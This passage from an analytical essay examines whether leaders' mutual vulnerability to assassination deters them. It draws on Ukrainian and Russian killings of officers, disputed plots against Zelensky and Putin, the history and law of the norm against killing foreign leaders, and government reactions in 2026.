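Russia and Ukraine are the best test of what happens when both sides can strike important people in the other's country. Ukraine has killed several Russian generals far from the front. A bomb hidden in a scooter killed Igor Kirillov, who led Russia's chemical and nuclear defense troops, in Moscow in December 2024. Car bombs in and around Moscow killed Lieutenant General Yaroslav Moskalik, a senior officer of the General Staff, in April 2025 and Lieutenant General Fanil Sarvarov that December.

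Another car bomb exploded outside Moscow in June 2026. According to Meduza's *Damir Davydov headed Russia’s missile forces* (2026), several sources identified the victim as the head of the Defense Ministry's missile and artillery directorate, but the authorities did not name him that day. The Jerusalem Post's *Russia probes two car bombing incidents, one military official dead* cites a Russian outlet that said this was the first time the authorities had refused to name an army official after his killing. An officer also died in a car bombing in St. Petersburg in November. Euronews' *Russian officer killed by car bomb as murder probe begins* (2026) notes that Kyiv rarely claims responsibility for these attacks.

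The killings caused trouble in Moscow. Three days after Sarvarov's death, Putin met his security chiefs, and the leaked intelligence report describes the meeting as tense. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said the attacks were spreading fear and disorganization in the armed forces and criticized the intelligence services for failing to anticipate them. The head of the Federal Security Service (FSB) replied that nobody could prevent every attack and blamed the Defense Ministry for having no unit to guard its top officers. The head of the National Guard said he had no men to spare.

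Putin then gave ten more generals, but not Davydov, the protection that previously only Gerasimov had received. An attacker who cannot reach these generals can target other senior officers with less protection, and Russia has far too many to guard them all this way.

In a CEPA essay, DiCianna predicted that assassinations would make security-obsessed states look inward, and there is some evidence that this happened. An FSB officer told IStories that his unit was struggling to get wiretaps approved in ordinary criminal cases because the equipment was being used to monitor the government. Moscow's internet shutdowns, which disrupt life for millions, were reportedly at least partly for Putin's security. But Russia was still fighting in late 2026, and no available evidence shows that the killings made its officers refuse promotions or its government reduce its demands.

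Ukraine has accused Russia of similar plots. In July 2025 a gunman in Kyiv killed Ivan Voronych, a colonel in Ukraine's security service, the SBU. A year later Zelensky said that the commander of the Khartiia brigade, Ihor Obolienskyi, had survived an assassination attempt. Zelensky promised that Ukraine would respond, according to *Comandant al armatei ucrainene, țința unei tentative de asasinat* (Stan, 2026).

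In other cases the SBU says it stopped the attacker in time:

- In August 2026 it accused a 63-year-old pensioner of agreeing to put explosives under the driver's seat of a defense company head's car (Taradiuk 2026, *Ukraine thwarts FSB assassination plot against defense company head*).
- In November it accused a former soldier of parking a car with a bomb in its door outside a special forces commander's home, and of setting up a dashcam in a second car to film the explosion (Vivdych 2026, *Ex-soldier recruited by Russia's GRU was caught meters from a bomb*).

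The SBU has an interest in advertising its successes, so these accusations should be read with some caution. If they are accurate, both governments depend heavily on recruits with simple bombs. A weaker state can kill a general who parks on the street without AI or missiles, although a president is much harder to reach.

The claims about the two presidents are more disputed.

| Date | Reported target | What happened | What is in dispute |
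|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Kremlin | Russia said it shot down two explosive drones while Putin was elsewhere | Ukraine denied involvement, but American officials thought a Ukrainian unit was probably responsible |
| March 2024 | Zelensky, in Odesa | A Russian missile killed five people near his meeting with Greece's prime minister | Whether Russia was aiming at the leaders |
| May 2024 | Zelensky | Ukraine arrested two colonels in the service that guards him | Ukraine said they worked for Russia |
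| June 2025 | Zelensky, at an airport in Poland | The SBU said it and Polish officials had foiled a plot | The account comes mainly from the SBU |
| December 2025 | Putin's residence in the Novgorod region | Russia said it shot down 91 drones | Ukraine denied the attack, and American officials concluded that it had not aimed at the residence |

Ukrainian officials say Zelensky has survived dozens of assassination attempts since 2022. One of his advisers said Russia had planned to win quickly by sending groups into Kyiv to remove Ukraine's leaders.

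The December 2025 claim came during negotiations to end the war, and Russia said it would reconsider its position in the talks. An accusation of attempted assassination can therefore disrupt diplomacy even if the attack never happened.

The evidence that either side has spared the other's president is weak. Naftali Bennett, Israel's prime minister when Russia invaded, said he asked Putin in March 2022 whether he planned to kill Zelensky. Bennett said Putin promised not to, and that he passed this on to Zelensky. If Ukraine's later accusations of Russian plots to kill Zelensky are true, Putin either broke the promise or never meant it to last. Kyrylo Budanov, who then headed Ukraine's military intelligence, said in a July 2024 interview that attempts to kill Putin had so far failed. Both presidents are still alive, but that may be due more to their guards than to restraint by either side.

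### Whether shared danger would restrain everyone

Optimists can hope that all leaders will behave better once each can kill any of the others. The tacit agreement among politicians, which Dourado dislikes, would then cover more governments and be more reliable.

The means of attack are spreading. Moscow said that Ukraine launched 1,336 drones into Russia in one night in mid-November 2026, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026). Culverwell's *Russia claims over 1,000 Ukrainian drones downed in one night* (2026) reports that two weeks later Russia claimed to have shot down 1,017 overnight across 20 regions, including the one around Moscow. These are Russian figures, but a much poorer country can clearly reach its enemy's capital region, although finding a particular leader there is still a separate problem.

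The hope also depends on every leader having something to fear. In this invented example, three leaders would each gain 0.1 from killing a rival, and each values their own life at 1. The first row counts only danger beyond what each leader already faces.

| | President who appears in public | President in a bunker | Militant leader already on a kill list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of death if the victim's side blames him and retaliates | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
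| Expected loss if it blames him 90 percent of the time | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Expected loss if it blames him 20 percent of the time | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Only the public president has a reason to hold back, because only his expected loss is greater than 0.1, and he no longer has one if the killing is hard to trace. More capable weapons would help restrain the man in the bunker if they could reach him, but would do little to restrain the militant.

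Democracies are likely to be the most exposed. *Assassination as a Tool of Foreign Policy*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that autocrats can live in bunkers with little effect on their ability to govern, whereas elected politicians are supposed to meet ordinary people. After a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, he gave outdoor speeches from behind bulletproof glass. A mayor or a member of parliament seldom gets that kind of protection. Another concern in the post is that politics would increasingly attract people who want power enough to ignore mortal danger, and such people would be harder to deter. But Putin's case suggests that hiding harms an autocrat more than the post assumes.

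Ukraine's government has killed several Russian generals, even though its president is more visible than Putin. This does not fit the expectation that democracies would be the more cautious side. One possible reason, based on the table, is that killing a general adds little to Zelensky's danger if he believes Russia has been trying to kill him since 2022.

Attribution is a second weakness. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, observe that an aggressor is deterred only if he thinks he might get caught. Satellites would detect a nuclear missile launch, but AI could help create weapons that are hard to trace, or help spread disinformation about who carried out an attack. They are writing about weapons in general, but assassinations already have this problem. A pensioner with a bomb may not know which government is paying him. A third country could kill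 a leader in the hope that his government would blame its usual enemy.

Identifying the killer may not be enough either. Cronin lists several killings that investigators traced to governments, including Russia's poisoning of former intelligence officer Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006 and North Korea's use of a nerve agent on Kim Jong Un's half-brother at a Malaysian airport in 2017. The penalties had little effect. But a government would probably respond much more strongly to the killing of its president than Britain did to the killing of an exile.

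The threat of a strike is least likely to deter armed groups whose leaders already expect to die. In August 2025 Israel killed the prime minister and several other ministers of the Houthi government in Yemen. The Houthis still fired missiles at Israel during the war with Iran the following March.

### How killing foreign leaders became taboo

To protect their leaders, governments have long relied on both fear and a norm against killing one another's leaders. The norm comes partly from ideas about honor. Roman historians say that in the third century BC, a consul warned King Pyrrhus, who was at war with Rome, that Pyrrhus's doctor had offered to poison him. The 17th-century jurist Hugo Grotius thought it lawful to kill an enemy anywhere, but condemned killers who betrayed someone's trust.

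The political scientist Ward Thomas traces the norm against assassination from Roman times and asks why it often outweighs other moral rules, such as the duty to avoid disproportionate killing. Thomas (2000), in *Norms and Security*, argues that great powers supported the ban because it strengthened their position against weaker states and groups, and because it made large-scale war, the violence they were best at, look legitimate by comparison. The country with the biggest army benefits if everyone settles disputes with armies. A few weeks after the September 11 attacks, Thomas (2001), in the Boston Globe article *Another tool against terror*, called assassination a classic "weapon of the weak" and warned that if the United States dropped the norm, it would reshuffle "a deck that was stacked in its favor".

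AI-enabled targeting may have changed this calculation. Israel and the United States killed Khamenei using hacked networks, jets and control of the air, means that weak states do not have. A strong state that can kill leaders this way has less interest in a ban. Thomas's argument would apply again if weaker states acquired similar means, but by then it might be too late to restore the norm.

The norm against assassinating foreign leaders appears to have a strong record. Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Assassinating Sovereigns and American Foreign Policy* (2020) cites data showing that foreign states assassinated only ten national leaders between 1875 and 2004. That count excludes failed attempts, such as the American plots against Castro, so it partly reflects how hard leaders were to kill.

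Governments also used to deny such attempts. When American aircraft bombed Qaddafi's compound in 1986, officials insisted that he was not personally the target. Cronin argues that such secrecy and denial helped preserve the norm, because a government that hides an act implicitly accepts that it is wrong. The Duke article describes the 2003 attacks on Saddam Hussein as the first open strikes by one state meant to kill another's leader. In 2026, Trump himself announced Khamenei's death.

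### What the law forbids

A 1973 UN convention, adopted in New York, requires its members to punish anyone who murders or kidnaps an "internationally protected person". The term covers diplomats and some other officials, but it covers heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers only while they are in a foreign country. People who describe the convention as a general ban on killing foreign leaders therefore overstate its scope. It would cover an Iranian foreign minister who flew to Qatar for talks, but it did not cover Khamenei in his own compound in Tehran.

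The American ban on assassination is a presidential order, which Gerald Ford issued in 1976 after a Senate committee exposed CIA plots against Castro and others. Ronald Reagan's 1981 version, still in force, prohibits government employees from taking part in assassination but does not define the term, and a president can change it. In 2001 a congressman proposed abolishing the ban, but his bill attracted no cosponsors. Thomas considers the order legally redundant because international law already prohibits assassination.

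The law permits more once a war has begun. Thomas explains that a state may then kill any legitimate combatant by lawful means, including a cruise missile or a uniformed sniper, but may not get close to an enemy leader under false pretenses. In *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, the philosopher Michael Walzer (2016) agrees that military leaders are legitimate targets but writes that the laws of war protect political leaders, because they will negotiate the peace.

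Their accounts are hardest to reconcile when the same person is head of state and military commander. Britain's king is formally head of the armed forces but does not direct them, so few people would call him a combatant. Khamenei was Iran's commander in chief and made real military decisions, so supporters of the strike can reasonably argue that he was a lawful target in a war. But he died in the war's opening attack, and the UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Even if he was a lawful target, the attack may still have been illegal. Supporters could answer that the war of June 2025 had never properly ended.

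Walzer also worries that easy strikes tempt governments to relax their rules. American officials once tried to add Afghan drug dealers to their target list because the Taliban profited from the trade, and NATO allies apparently blocked the plan. He suspects that governments may add people to such lists just because they can reach them. This would increase the danger to leaders who have not attacked anyone, and that danger undermines deterrence.

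### Rulers and the soldiers they send

The main moral objection to the norm against killing leaders is that it protects rulers at the expense of soldiers. Dourado and Laird both suspect politicians of protecting themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy post, which accuses no one of bad faith, argues that it is strange to permit killing enemy soldiers, many of whom have done nothing wrong, but not the ruler who sent them. Its example is Idi Amin, whom Tanzania drove from power by invading Uganda. The post argues that killing Amin alone would have been better than a war if it could have ended his murders.

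This example is hard to answer on moral grounds. Defenders of the norm usually make the practical argument that someone has to make peace, and that governments cannot negotiate if every serious dispute puts their negotiators' lives at risk. Walzer makes an exception for leaders with whom negotiation is unimaginable, such as Hitler. That exception is sensible, but a government at war can easily persuade itself that its enemy is another Hitler.

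The objection supports leadership strikes only where they are likely to prevent the fighting. In the Amin example, killing the ruler replaces the invasion, and Ugandan and Tanzanian soldiers live. In Iran, the killing came at the start of a large bombing campaign, and many soldiers and civilians died anyway. Few of the cases since 1945 resemble the Amin example.

### How governments reacted in 2026

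Reactions to Maduro's capture split largely along political lines. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Uruguay and Spain jointly rejected it, Argentina's president welcomed it, and the UN secretary-general called it a dangerous precedent. The United States, which had not recognized Maduro as Venezuela's legitimate president for years, described the raid as a law enforcement operation.

Russia and China condemned the killing of Khamenei. Britain, France and Germany stressed that they had not taken part in the attack, but directed their strongest criticism at Iran's retaliation against its neighbors. The Security Council could do little about either operation, because the United States can veto its resolutions.

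Threatened leaders' actions may reveal more than their official statements. Putin hid more carefully and Kim Jong Un strengthened his formal authority over his nuclear weapons, but neither gave up any weapons or ended a war.
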